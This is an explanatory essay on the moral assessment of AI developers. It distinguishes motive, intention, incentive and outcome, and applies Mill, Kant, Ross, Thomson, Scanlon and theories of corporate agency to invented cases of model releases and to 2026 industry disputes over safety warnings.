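# Judging AI Developers: Motives, Conduct, Incentives and Anger

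## What people judge when they judge an AI developer

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Journalists, legislators, investors, employees and users make moral judgements about these companies and the people who run them, such as calling a release reckless or an executive greedy. These judgements may be about what a company did, why it did it, what it promised, what incentives it faced, or how things turned out. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree because they are judging different things.

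A dispute in the autumn of 2026 involved most of the things people judge. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were “gambling with our lives”. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he mostly agreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed it, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Throughout this period, these executives' companies kept competing to build stronger models. Anthropic also sold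 shares to the public in November, after telling investors that advanced AI could pose “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”. The risk factors in its filing ran to 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

Some observers think AI company leaders are sincere in their warnings about AI. The essayist Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies to enrich. Others attribute the warnings to greed. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of disaster generate press and impress investors. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* reports that the US vice-president, JD Vance, likened the companies' requests for regulation to a “trojan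 horse”. Still others think the leaders are trapped. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that every company might prefer a cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious company in it.

These readings are compatible. Samrat X and Sharma propose a separate camp for people who think both that the AI bosses may be fooling everyone and that AI may kill everyone. Serazio (2026), a media scholar, similarly argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps sell the product, “intentional or not”.

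### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, was founded in 2021. Its founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Google and Meta are large listed corporations with other businesses to support their AI work, and xAI, which makes Grok, is part of Musk's SpaceX.

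Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing and another $26 billion from big companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and Google, which competes with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. OpenAI was still privately held in December 2026. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, while its investors were growing more concerned about its finances, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The leading developers also publish safety policies, in which they state which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they commit to do if they find them.

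### Conduct, intention, motive, incentive, stated values and outcome

Take an invented company that has planned eight weeks of safety tests for a new model. In the third week its chief executive learns that a rival is about to launch, and she releases the model at once, with five weeks of tests undone. (The company and its numbers are illustrative.)

*Conduct* is what a person or company does or omits, including what it says and conceals. Here it includes the release, the tests the company skipped, and the announcement. If the company tells customers that the model “passed our safety tests”, it behaves worse than a company that cuts the same five weeks of testing and admits it.

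An *intention* is what someone means to do or bring about. The chief executive means to reach customers before the rival does. She does not mean for anyone to be harmed, though she may well foresee that skipping the tests makes harm more likely. Her *motive* is the desire or concern that moves her to act, and we can't tell what it is from her intention alone. She may want the money, or she may fear that the rival is careless and will set the pattern for everyone else if it gets there first. Quite possibly she has both motives and could not say how much each one counts.

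An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that gives anyone in a given position a reason to act, whether or not it influences them. Suppose a large customer will sign with whichever company launches first. That contract is available both to a chief executive who cares only about money and to one who never thinks about it, so an investigator who finds the contract does not yet know why the executive acted. Critics often infer motives from incentives without further evidence. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former congressman, examines what three of the leading executives each have at stake. This produces a useful list of incentives, but he would need more evidence to establish the executives' motives.

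*Stated values* are the aims and principles a developer publicly claims, from its mission statement down to specific commitments. If the invented company has published a policy of never releasing a model before the full eight weeks, the early release also breaks a promise. Stated values and incentives can openly conflict. In a memo late in 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that revenue would be their most important business metric and, as Mint reports, urged them to resist pressures “which get in the way of the mission”.

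The *outcome* is what happens as a result of the decision. Perhaps nobody is harmed, or perhaps a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's records. One of the missing tests would have revealed that the model could do this. The chief executive made the same decision on the same information in either case.

Small changes to the case separate these elements further. A second company runs all eight weeks of tests, but only because its insurer insists, so its careful conduct has a self-interested motive. At a third, a forged report convinces the chief executive that the tests are complete, and she releases a half-tested model without meaning to cut corners. A fourth tests its model fully and from good motives, but a criminal still finds a way to use it against the hospital.

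### Three verdicts

People can also ask different questions about the early release. *Permissibility* is a verdict on the act, and concerns whether anyone may do it at all. *Blame* is a verdict on a person or group for the attitude or fault that the act reveals. *Trustworthiness* is a forecast of how far others can rely on the agent to act well in future.

The verdicts often agree, which is probably why people run them together. The forged report separates them. Releasing a half-tested model exposed the public to a risk it should not have had to bear, and yet the deceived chief executive is hardly to blame, unless she ought to have checked. It can also go the other way. Imagine a chief executive who orders a release in the belief that half the tests are missing, and does not care, while her engineers have quietly finished them all. There was nothing wrong with releasing that model and a good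 deal wrong with her. (Philosophers dispute whether a bad motive can ever make an otherwise acceptable act wrong.)

Whether to trust a company is a separate question from whether its conduct was permissible or blameworthy. The company that tests only to satisfy its insurer may have done nothing impermissible or blameworthy so far, but a customer has good reason to ask what happens when the insurance contract ends. Suppose the company that released early last year has since given an outside evaluator the power to delay its launches. It is still to blame for last year's release, but customers now have more reason to trust it than they did then.

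Each verdict requires different evidence. Whether an action was permissible depends on how large the risk was, who bore it and what the company had promised them. Blame depends on what the decision-makers knew, or should have known, and on how much they cared. Trust depends on the company's record and on the incentives and controls that will be in place next time.

Much of the argument over the September warnings went wrong by answering a complaint about conduct with claims about who was behind it. Coxon had complained that “neither company is acting responsibly”. Parker Thayer, a researcher, answered that the accounts which first spread the complaint belonged to people in the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies, and Musk called the affair a “psy op”. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out these allegations. If Thayer is right about every link, that might be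 a reason to trust the campaign less, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI take adequate care with their models.

Defences of the companies can also answer the wrong criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), responded to Coxon by writing that “we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans”. That is a relevant reply to anyone who thinks the company is deceiving people by warning of doom to sell a product it privately considers harmless. But it makes the company's position harder to defend against Coxon, because a developer that believes its own warning and builds the product anyway has to justify the risk and cannot claim it was unaware of the danger.

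People can also distrust a speaker and believe what the speaker says. Kinzinger refuses to rely on Musk's judgement about AI because of what Musk did with Twitter and with the federal government, but he still takes the danger of AI seriously. These opinions are consistent, because his forecast about Musk is separate from his view of the technology.

### Motives, effects or the system

Even people who keep the verdicts apart disagree about where an assessor should look. Some look first to the leaders' motives. Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, does so in *How to think about the AI gods* (2026), a profile distilled from Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. He says that knowing what motivates Amodei, Altman and Hassabis “helps explain their business strategies, public posturing and conflicts”. He presents Amodei as a survivalist whose worry goes back to the atomic bomb and who believes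 he must reach AGI before reckless people do. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the bomb's making, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped to launch the American bomb project and then tried to restrain the weapon's use. VandeHei describes Altman as a seller with an unshakable belief in scale who, according to many former colleagues, tells different people different things. He describes Hassabis as a scientist who wanted a careful, internationally governed laboratory and found himself in a race.

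This is a claim about explanation and prediction, so it bears mainly on trust. If fear of a reckless rival really moves Amodei, he will probably slow down when rivals do and press on when they do not, which an observer could at least check. But the profiles themselves give reasons to doubt the method. VandeHei writes of Altman that “the purpose is the mystery”, and his advice for reading Altman (expect the biggest and fastest, at almost any cost) comes from watching what Altman does. The profiles also give three men three different motives, while all three run companies that race to build larger models. A motive that only one of them has is unlikely to explain the race.

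Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks speculating about what billionaires believe is a waste of time, because outsiders cannot get far with it and do not need to. “Regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe”, she writes, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does, among which she counts data centres and AI weapons. Her claim that outsiders do not need to know the motives is the stronger one, because one can study how a warning affects public debate without knowing whether it is sincere. But Lennard returns to motives when she calls the timing of the warnings “suspicious”, since a mere side effect would not be suspicious.

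Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, is more consistent on this point. He accepts that the industry's moral talk may be a cynical bid to stand out in the market, but says it still demands attention because what matters is who gets to decide how people use the technology. The answer to that question does not depend on whether the executives are sincere.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology design, blames the system. He told GZERO Media in an interview that ethics “gets thrown out the window relative to the incentive”. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a podcast in November 2025 that competition pushes everyone to take “the most shortcuts”. The incentives he has in mind include more than greed. In a question-and-answer session from the Center for Humane Technology, his colleague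 Aza Raskin called it a pet peeve that people reduce technology companies' whole incentive system to profit, and Harris added that social media companies were competing to dominate the market for attention.

The system view explains why companies with such different leaders are so alike, which the profiles leave unexplained. It also fits Amodei's proposals, which depend on coordination across the industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone (Umoh 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). It is more doubtful as an excuse. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* gives both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that laboratories that want to slow down can simply do so. Amodei answers that they need at least a waiver from competition law, because regulators might otherwise treat a collective slowdown as collusion. His answer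 does not explain why one company could not slow down by itself, so the system view has to rely on the fear of losing to a rival to explain that.

Leaders have more control over some pressures than others. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust the company set up to protect its mission can elect or remove a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot order Anthropic to hurry, though it could still lose ground to competitors if it waits.

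### The order of an assessment

An assessor does best to decide first what kind of judgment to make, because different judgments require different evidence. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know whether the release is permissible, and doesn't need to judge the chief executive's character. An engineer considering a job at the same company needs to predict how it will behave. The assessor then decides whom to judge, since a leader, an employee and the whole company may have known and controlled very different things.

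The assessor then examines the evidence, starting with what the developer did and how that compares with what it promised, since this is easiest to establish. She next considers the risks the developer took, given the information it had, and what resulted from them. The developer's excuses, chiefly competitive pressure and the claim that someone else would have built the same thing, are worth considering only after this. Motives come late because they are the hardest part to establish and a verdict on the shortened test may not need them. An assessor who appeals to motives has to show how she knows them and check that she is answering the developer's argument rather than changing the subject.

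The last step is to judge whether anger is justified. People may well feel angry from the start, but they can't tell whether their anger is justified until they have taken the earlier steps, because that depends on whether anyone did wrong, and who.

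## Whether motive changes the verdict

Suppose that in the same month two companies, Alder and Birch, release identical AI models that read hospital records and warn doctors when a patient is about to become seriously ill. Both companies spent eight weeks on testing, fitted the same safeguards and published the same list of remaining risks. Alder's leaders wanted to save lives, while Birch's wanted to beat a rival to a stock listing. Most people will think better of Alder, but it is harder to say whether Birch did anything wrong that Alder did not.

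### The act and the person

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that motive matters a great deal to our opinion of a person but not at all to whether the act was right. In his example, someone who saves a drowning man does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out in order to torture him, and surely, Davies said, nobody would call that rescue morally right.

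Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant intends something quite different from what an ordinary rescuer intends, because pulling the man out is only the first step in torturing him. For Mill, the morality of an act depends entirely on what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it, and “when it makes no difference in the act, makes none in the morality”.

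Alder and Birch both mean to put a tested model into hospitals and keep its safeguards running, so Mill would judge the two releases alike. He would think worse of Birch's leaders if their eagerness for the listing revealed a habit of mind likely to lead to harmful acts. The tyrant's case also suggests how Birch's release could be wrong from the start. If Birch plans to switch off its expensive safeguards as soon as it has sold its shares, the launch is the first step in a worse act, even though it looks exactly like Alder's at the time.

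Birch seems to differ from the tyrant because the tyrant plans to do something further to the man he rescues, while Birch (as first described) plans nothing further that affects patients. Mill's distinction has to be applied with care, though, since one could say that Birch intends to win the listing just as the tyrant intends the torture. Before calling Birch's release wrong because of the listing, an assessor should find out what else Birch plans to do.

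Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, reaches a similar verdict on the act by different reasoning. He describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. This is honest, but where trade is brisk the merchant's own interest requires a fixed price, so his honesty is no evidence that he acts from duty. J. David Velleman retells the case with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants more customers, while the other would rather cheat and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both do what duty requires, but for Kant only the reluctant shopkeeper's act has "moral worth".

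Birch resembles the merchant, but Alder may not do much better by Kant's standard. Kant says people who help others because they enjoy making them happy deserve praise and encouragement, but that their acts have no moral worth either. If Alder's leaders acted out of sympathy for patients rather than a sense of duty, Kant would deny their release moral worth too. Many readers find this too severe, but an assessor of AI companies does not need to decide whether they are right.

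Kant's more useful point here is that when someone does the right thing for a reason unrelated to its being right, the match between the motive and the right act is “contingent and precarious”. The merchant has a reason to be honest for as long as his trade depends on it. Birch has a reason to test carefully for as long as investors would punish a failure. Kant adds that such reasons produce wrong acts more often than right ones, but he gives no evidence for this empirical claim. Good laws can also make self-interest a fairly dependable reason for care. But his point explains why someone might approve of Birch's release and still hesitate to rely on Birch.

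### What a decision-maker should look at

Neither argument shows why motive should be irrelevant to the rightness of an act. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, W. D. Ross considers a man who repays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit, and another who repays one in the hope that his creditor will gamble the money away. Ross thinks both men did their duty, although it is natural to say that neither did what he ought to have done. He gives four arguments that our duty is to do certain acts, and that it is never our duty to do them from certain motives.

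Ross first argues that a duty cannot require a motive we may not have. Having a motive, he says, means thinking that an act would have a certain character and wanting to do an act of that kind, and nobody can produce a belief or a desire on the spot by choosing to. We can cultivate motives over months or years, but a duty applies now. Birch's board could order another week of testing this afternoon, but it could not make itself care about patients that quickly.

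This argument is weaker when the act is optional. A debtor has to pay, so if he were also forbidden to pay out of fear, he might have no permissible choice left. But Birch does not have to release anything. Even if its leaders cannot change what moves them, they can keep the model off the market until they have a better reason to sell it. So although we cannot choose our motives, we may still have a duty not to act on bad ones.

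Ross's next argument does not depend on whether we can control our motives. If we had a duty to act from any motive, he says, it would surely be the sense of duty, since that is the best motive. But to act from a sense of duty is to do something because you think it is your duty. So someone who says "it is your duty to do this from a sense of duty" is asking you to act on the thought that the act alone is your duty, which he himself denies. Adding the motive to that thought only repeats the problem, and so on without end. L. A. Reid objected that there is no regress, because one of these duties concerns an action and the other concerns a state of mind. Ross replied that we still cannot choose the state of mind, because if the sense of duty does not already move us when we decide, we cannot summon it by deciding.

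Ross's remaining arguments concern how people decide what to do. Someone who sincerely wants to know what her duty is will do whichever act turns out to be her duty, because it is her duty. Her motive would be the same whichever act that was, so it can't be what makes one act her duty and another not. Ross also observes that when people try to work out what they ought to do, they consider things like how each option would affect others and whether it would break a promise.

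He accepts that people should sometimes examine their motives. If someone makes you an attractive offer, it is wise to ask whether you are about to accept it simply because it is pleasant, since wanting pleasure can lead you to skip the question of duty or answer it dishonestly. A chief executive who hopes to list her company on the stock market has good reason to check whether that is why eight weeks of tests seem enough to her. If it is, she has learned only that she should look at the tests again, and they may still be enough.

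Ross still faults the selfish debtor. The man has paid what he owed, but his act has no moral worth, and if he acts this way all his life, he neglects his duty to develop a sense of duty. Roger Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on an earlier statement of Ross's view, points out that an opponent could praise the repayment while denying that the debtor deserves praise. Hospitals could say something similar about Birch, which has given them a useful and well-tested tool for reasons that do it no credit.

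In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson extends the argument from motive to intention by arguing against the Doctrine of Double Effect. Roughly, the doctrine permits an act that causes harm if the act is done to bring about a good result, the good is in proportion to the harm, and the harm is not intended as the means. Under the doctrine, a pilot fighting a just war may bomb a weapons factory even though he foresees that children in the hospital next door will die, but he may not bomb in order to kill the children and frighten the enemy into surrender.

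Thomson imagines the pilot asking us for advice. He describes the factory and the hospital and asks whether he may drop the bombs. If the doctrine is correct, we should tell him that it depends on what he would intend in dropping them. Thomson finds this absurd, because a pilot can't settle whether he may bomb a town by "looking inward". The same reply would be odd from a safety adviser at Birch. If the board asks whether it may release the model, she should talk about the test results and the patients, not about whether the directors are thinking of the sick or the share price.

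Another of Thomson's examples separates permissibility from fault. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner, so he buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says Alfred may give it to her, since she needs it to live, although he will be gravely at fault if he does. Mill might well disagree, because he makes the morality of an act depend on what the agent wills, and Alfred wills a killing. But Mill and Thomson agree about Birch, whose leaders do not intend to harm anyone.

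In his contribution to Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why so many people think intention matters. Suppose a hospital has enough of a drug to save either one patient with an advanced illness or five with a milder form of it. Everyone agrees it may save the five. Now suppose the five need organ transplants instead, and a doctor withholds the drug from the one patient so that he will die and his organs can go to the five. This is plainly wrong, and a natural explanation is that the doctor intends the patient's death.

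Scanlon thinks this gets the explanation backwards. Withholding the drug is wrong because other people's need for a patient's organs cannot justify leaving him untreated. A doctor who wrongly thinks it can will intend the patient's death, so the bad intention accompanies the wrong act. Scanlon says we can use a moral principle to guide a decision in advance or to appraise afterwards how someone made it. We appraise the agent's actual reasons, but those reasons usually don't determine whether the act was permissible.

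The reasons that justify an act may therefore be quite different from the reasons that moved the person who did it. The patients who will live justify Birch's release if anything does, even if nobody at Birch gave them a thought. Likewise, Alder's good motive gives it no extra permission. If Alder had skipped five weeks of tests out of a sincere wish to save lives, it would still need evidence, beyond its leaders' sincerity, that the earlier launch would probably save enough lives to justify the extra risk.

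### Meaning and prediction

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) treats motive differently. He distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he did. Allan Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what is morally required, but not for the reasons that make it required. The man has no complaint about being spared, but he has learned that the tyrant would have had him tortured if that had been better publicity, and this ought to change how he feels about the tyrant.

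Scanlon treats blame as a response to what an action means. Patients who learn why Birch released the model might reasonably resent having been a means to a share price, even though the model helped them. They would have more to resent if they learned that Birch's leaders had not cared whether it worked. Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson call this kind of regard or disregard for others "quality of will". But Birch may have wanted the listing and still cared about patients, since a company can want money without being willing to hurt people for it.

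Motives also help to predict what someone will do, and Scanlon allows that they can affect permissibility in this indirect way. If I break a promise to you because I want to hurt you, I will probably look for other ways to hurt you, so my act carries risks that an ordinary broken promise does not. Birch's motive may also carry a risk. Hospitals will rely on the model for years, and somebody has to keep checking it as their patients and equipment change. Alder has as much reason to do this in the third year as on launch day. Birch will lose its original reason for taking care once it has listed, though it may gain others, such as fear of lawsuits.

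If Birch's motive makes it likely that nobody will maintain the model, a regulator has a reason to refuse the release. But her objection is to the likely neglect, so she could resolve it by requiring Birch to set aside money for maintenance or hand the work to an outside body. After that, the motive would give her no further reason to object. Anton Markoč (2016) allows for this in defending the view that intentions are “non-derivatively irrelevant” to permissibility, which means they can matter only because of something else, such as the harm they make more likely.

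The strength of this claim depends on how many exceptions one admits. In her review of *Moral Dimensions*, Lisa Grover reports Scanlon's view that permissibility “rarely depends” on the agent's reasons, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

### The case for letting motive count

The strictest versions of these arguments are fairly recent. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, says that until about forty years earlier most moral philosophers accepted that intention can affect permissibility. By the time he wrote, the opposing arguments had probably made the Doctrine of Double Effect a minority view. McMahan thinks those arguments are weaker than their popularity suggests.

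He begins with Thomson's pilot. People deciding whether an act is permissible usually have no settled intention to inspect, because what they intend will depend on the answer. So nobody has to claim that they should decide by looking inward. But suppose the pilot already means to kill the children to spread terror, and asks whether he may bomb for that reason. Then it is not absurd to tell him he may not.

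McMahan also draws on Warren Quinn, who argued that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against harm that is merely foreseen. Frances Kamm objects that if the same bombs fall on the same children either way, the pilot's intention gives the children no additional ground for complaint. McMahan answers that her objection would prove too much. If a murderer is about to kill a man, and saving him would leave you with several broken bones, you may stand by. But nearly everyone thinks you may not shoot the man yourself a moment earlier so that surgeons can use his organs to save other people. Yet he would die in either case, so by Kamm's reasoning he has no additional complaint against you. If the difference between killing and letting die can matter even when the victim ends up no worse off, perhaps the difference between intended and foreseen harm can too.

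This is a serious reply, and McMahan adds that people who reject it need some other way to explain why terrorism is worse than a justified attack that kills as many bystanders. But even if he is right, his argument makes little difference to Birch's case, because McMahan's cases are about people who intend harm and Birch intends no harm to patients. The example would have to be quite different for the argument to apply. Birch might, for instance, have hoped that the model would fail in hospitals that had bought from its rival. An ordinary commercial motive is quite different from an intention to hurt people, although critics of AI companies sometimes write as if they were the same.

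Steven Sverdlik's *Motive and Rightness* (2011) defends the more general claim that motives, and not only intentions, sometimes affect whether an act is right or wrong. Sverdlik argues that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, explains this better than Kantian ethics or virtue ethics does. Some virtue ethicists hold that an act is right only if it comes from a good motive, and others that it is right only if a person of good character would do it. The first view implies that Birch acted wrongly, which is hard to believe when Birch's patients get exactly the same care as Alder's. The second implies that Birch acted rightly, since a good person might well have released the model too.

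The hard cases for Mill, Ross and Thomson are those in which two people outwardly do the same thing but only one seems to do wrong. Discrimination is probably the most difficult. Suppose a hundred equally suitable hospitals apply for early access to Alder's model, and Alder can serve only ten. It is free to turn down any one of them. But if it turns one down because most of the patients there are black, it wrongs that hospital and its patients, even though a lottery might have produced the same refusal.

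Here the reason for an act does seem to change whether the act is permissible. But the reason that matters is the basis on which Alder chose, which may differ from its underlying motive. Alder might have no racial feelings and exclude the hospital only to please a prejudiced investor, and the exclusion would be just as wrong. An assessor can often discover the basis of a choice from written criteria or a pattern of decisions, without finding out what anyone felt.

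Insincere promises are easier to judge. Kant considers someone in difficulty who makes a promise he does not intend to keep. He argues that everyone could not act on the same principle, because nobody would believe promises any more and making one would be pointless. A developer that promises outside researchers access to its next model, and never means to give it, does wrong on the day it makes the promise. A developer that makes the same promise sincerely and later fails to deliver commits a different fault. The difference is in what each intended when it made the promise. The first developer's promise would be insincere whether its motive was money or the good of humanity.

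Malice is a more doubtful exception. Scanlon discusses Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill the patient. The patient wants the drug, and the doctor gives it with relish. Her motive is a serious moral fault, but it would be odd to make the patient wait for a kinder doctor. Suppose that an AI company discovers a dangerous flaw in a rival's model and tells the public out of spite. If the public needs to know, the company may tell them. Spite might also lead it to publish before the rival has had a fair chance to fix the flaw, which could put users in danger. Something would then be wrong with the act, but we could explain what it was without mentioning the spite.

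### When the stated reason is a pretext

One change to the original example makes Birch's motive matter to what it did. Suppose both companies tell hospitals, "We are launching this month only because patients cannot safely wait." The hospitals take this as a sign that the companies will put patients first, so they hand over their records. Alder's statement is true, but Birch's is false because Birch launched this month to get ahead of its rival's listing.

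Birch has now told a lie that Alder has not, and the hospitals relied on it. Mill can accept this easily, since here the motive does make a difference in the act. Kant could object to the lie much as he objects to the insincere promise, because if every company gave whatever reason would win trust, hospitals would stop believing the reasons companies give. McMahan notes that even people who think intention is generally irrelevant make exceptions, such as when someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. A company that gains people's cooperation by telling them why it acts has put itself in much the same position.

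This does not refute Thomson, though. Birch's motive matters because Birch made a claim about it, and checking that claim requires looking at the motive. Why Birch lied is a separate question. It would have deceived the hospitals whether it lied to help its listing or because it honestly believed they would dither while patients died.

The lie also doesn't have to make everything else about the release wrong. The tests and safeguards are still the same as Alder's, and a patient whose life the model saves has no reason to wish it hadn't been released. Birch owes the hospitals the truth and a chance to reconsider what they agreed to on false information. If Birch had used the lie to avoid a legal waiting period, it would have had no right to launch when it did.

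Developers can also use safety as a pretext for secrecy. Suppose Birch refuses to let outside researchers examine its model and says the details would help criminals, when it really wants to hide a weakness from investors. An assessor can ask whether the details would help criminals. If they would, the refusal may be justified even though Birch's explanation is dishonest. If they wouldn't, the refusal lacks the justification Birch claimed for it, whether Birch was lying or mistaken. If Birch had both reasons, it would be unfair to call the safety reason a pretext merely because the other one existed.

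### Good motives and accountability

So far the comparison has favoured Alder whenever motive made a difference. But there is an objection to giving Alder much credit for its motive. Imagine a king who is tired of seeing his people die of disease and orders everyone to take a new vaccine. He means well, and his doctors have thought hard about it. Some of his subjects believe the vaccine will kill them, but they can't make him answer them or stop him. They are complaining about his unchecked power over them, and his kindness doesn't address that complaint.

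One reply is that accountability matters only as a way of getting good decisions. If the king's doctors have answered the critics' arguments and he follows their plan, it makes no difference whether he comes down from the castle to defend it himself. This is partly right, because the vaccine's safety doesn't depend on who defends it, and a good argument is just as good when a junior doctor makes it. But the reply works only if the doctors are right. Accountability is most useful when they are wrong, because somebody then has to be able to find the mistake and make the king change course. A kind king can make a mistake as easily as a selfish one, and he may be harder to argue with if he takes his good intentions as proof that he is right.

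Another reply is that if AI executives build something that kills everyone, they and their families will die too. That gives them a strong reason not to build it, but they may still misjudge the risk. People with a lot to gain are good at persuading themselves that a danger is remote or that somebody worse would take their place, and politicians have often adopted policies that hurt themselves along with everyone else. The reply is also weaker for harms that arrive slowly, or that fall on a tenth of the population while the executives profit.

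The objection shows that good motives cannot take the place of a check. Evan Hubinger's assurance that Anthropic's fears are earnest may be sincere, but it gives nobody outside the company any power over what it releases. The same holds for Altman, Musk and Hassabis when they endorse calls for caution, and for campaigners who offer their own selflessness as the reason to give them power over AI. Anthropic's mission trust is at least the right kind of arrangement, though one can ask how independent it is of the company that set it up. But the objection doesn't show that Alder's release was wrong, or worse than Birch's. If the same regulator can stop both companies, they are equally answerable, and if nobody can stop either, the public has the same complaint against both. A check also doesn't make a careless release acceptable, because the people doing the checking may be careless or may depend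 on the company for their jobs.

### When an assessor needs evidence of motive

An assessor can usually decide whether a release was permissible without knowing the company's reasons for it. Those reasons matter only when they are part of what the company did, as when it gave a false reason that others relied on, made a promise it did not mean to keep, or chose between people on a forbidden basis. The assessor may also need to know the company's plans, in case the release is the first step in something worse. If a critic says a release was wrong because the people behind it were greedy, the assessor can ask whether it would have been acceptable from a company with better motives. If so, the greed is a reason to criticise those people rather than the release.

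Blaming people for a decision requires evidence about them, but not always about their motives. If Birch's leaders had known the model was dangerous and sold it without telling anyone, they would be to blame whether they wanted money or glory. An assessor would need to find out their motive to call them greedy or malicious, or if they asked to be judged less harshly on the grounds that they ran the risk for other people's sake.

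Motive is one of several kinds of evidence she can use to decide how far to trust a company, and she needs it most when the other kinds are weak or missing. She can predict fairly well what Birch will do while a regulator watches it and its customers can leave, even if she has no idea what its leaders want. If Birch were about to gain a power that nobody could take back, she would have much more reason to ask about their motives. Even then, she would do better to argue for a check on Birch than to rely on her own judgment of its leaders.

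## Whom to judge: leaders, employees or the company

A critic who says that Birch released its model to win a stock listing may mean that Birch's leaders wanted the listing, or that the company itself had that aim and would have kept pursuing it if those leaders had left. The second claim makes sense only if a company can have aims of its own, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### Whether a company can have motives

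The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can act intentionally because they have what he called internal decision structures. Such a structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who has authority over what, and a set of rules, usually contained in company policy, that determines which decisions count as the company's. An engineer's remark over lunch that a model is ready is therefore not a company decision. But if the release committee approves the model by the proper procedure, on grounds that fit company policy, then the company has decided, for reasons of its own, to release it, even if one committee member was thinking only of her bonus.

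Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out what an agent is and then asks whether any groups qualify. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, as List points out in *Group Responsibility* (2019), so being an agent isn't enough to make something blameworthy. A responsible agent must also be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them. It needs the relevant information, or reasonable access to it, and control over its choice. List thinks a well-organised company can meet these requirements, while a crowd in a stampede does not.

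Anthony Quinton thought that talk of what a group wants is only an indirect way of talking about what its members want. That is plausible for his own example, the industrial working class, but less so for companies, whose aims can differ from those of the people who work there. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, imagine a chemical manufacturer called Acme that is committed both to profit and to protecting the environment. When the two conflict, Acme's directors may vote to weaken the environmental policy even though each privately cares about the environment, because they see their job as working out what follows from Acme's priorities. Or they may never learn of a cleaner option, because their subordinates dropped it before it reached the board.

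On this view, a company's motive is a priority that reliably guides what its staff do at work, whatever they privately want. *Corporate Sincerity* similarly proposes that a company is sincere when the values it expresses actually guide what it says or does. Suppose Birch's leaders all resign, and their successors have never cared about the listing but find that every bonus and deadline in the company depends on it. If the staff carry on as before, it is fair to say that Birch still wants the listing.

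### Three directors and a vote

The gap between a company and its directors can be wider than this, even when every director is honest and the board follows its own rules. In an invented example, a company's three directors must decide whether to release a model. They agree that they should release it only if it is safe enough and legal.

| | Is it safe enough? | Does the law allow it? | Should we release it? |
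|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on the release, they reject it two to one. If they vote separately on whether the model is safe and whether it is legal, a majority says yes to each, so they approve the release. The company then releases the model on the grounds that it is both safe and legal, although Ames is the only director who believes that.

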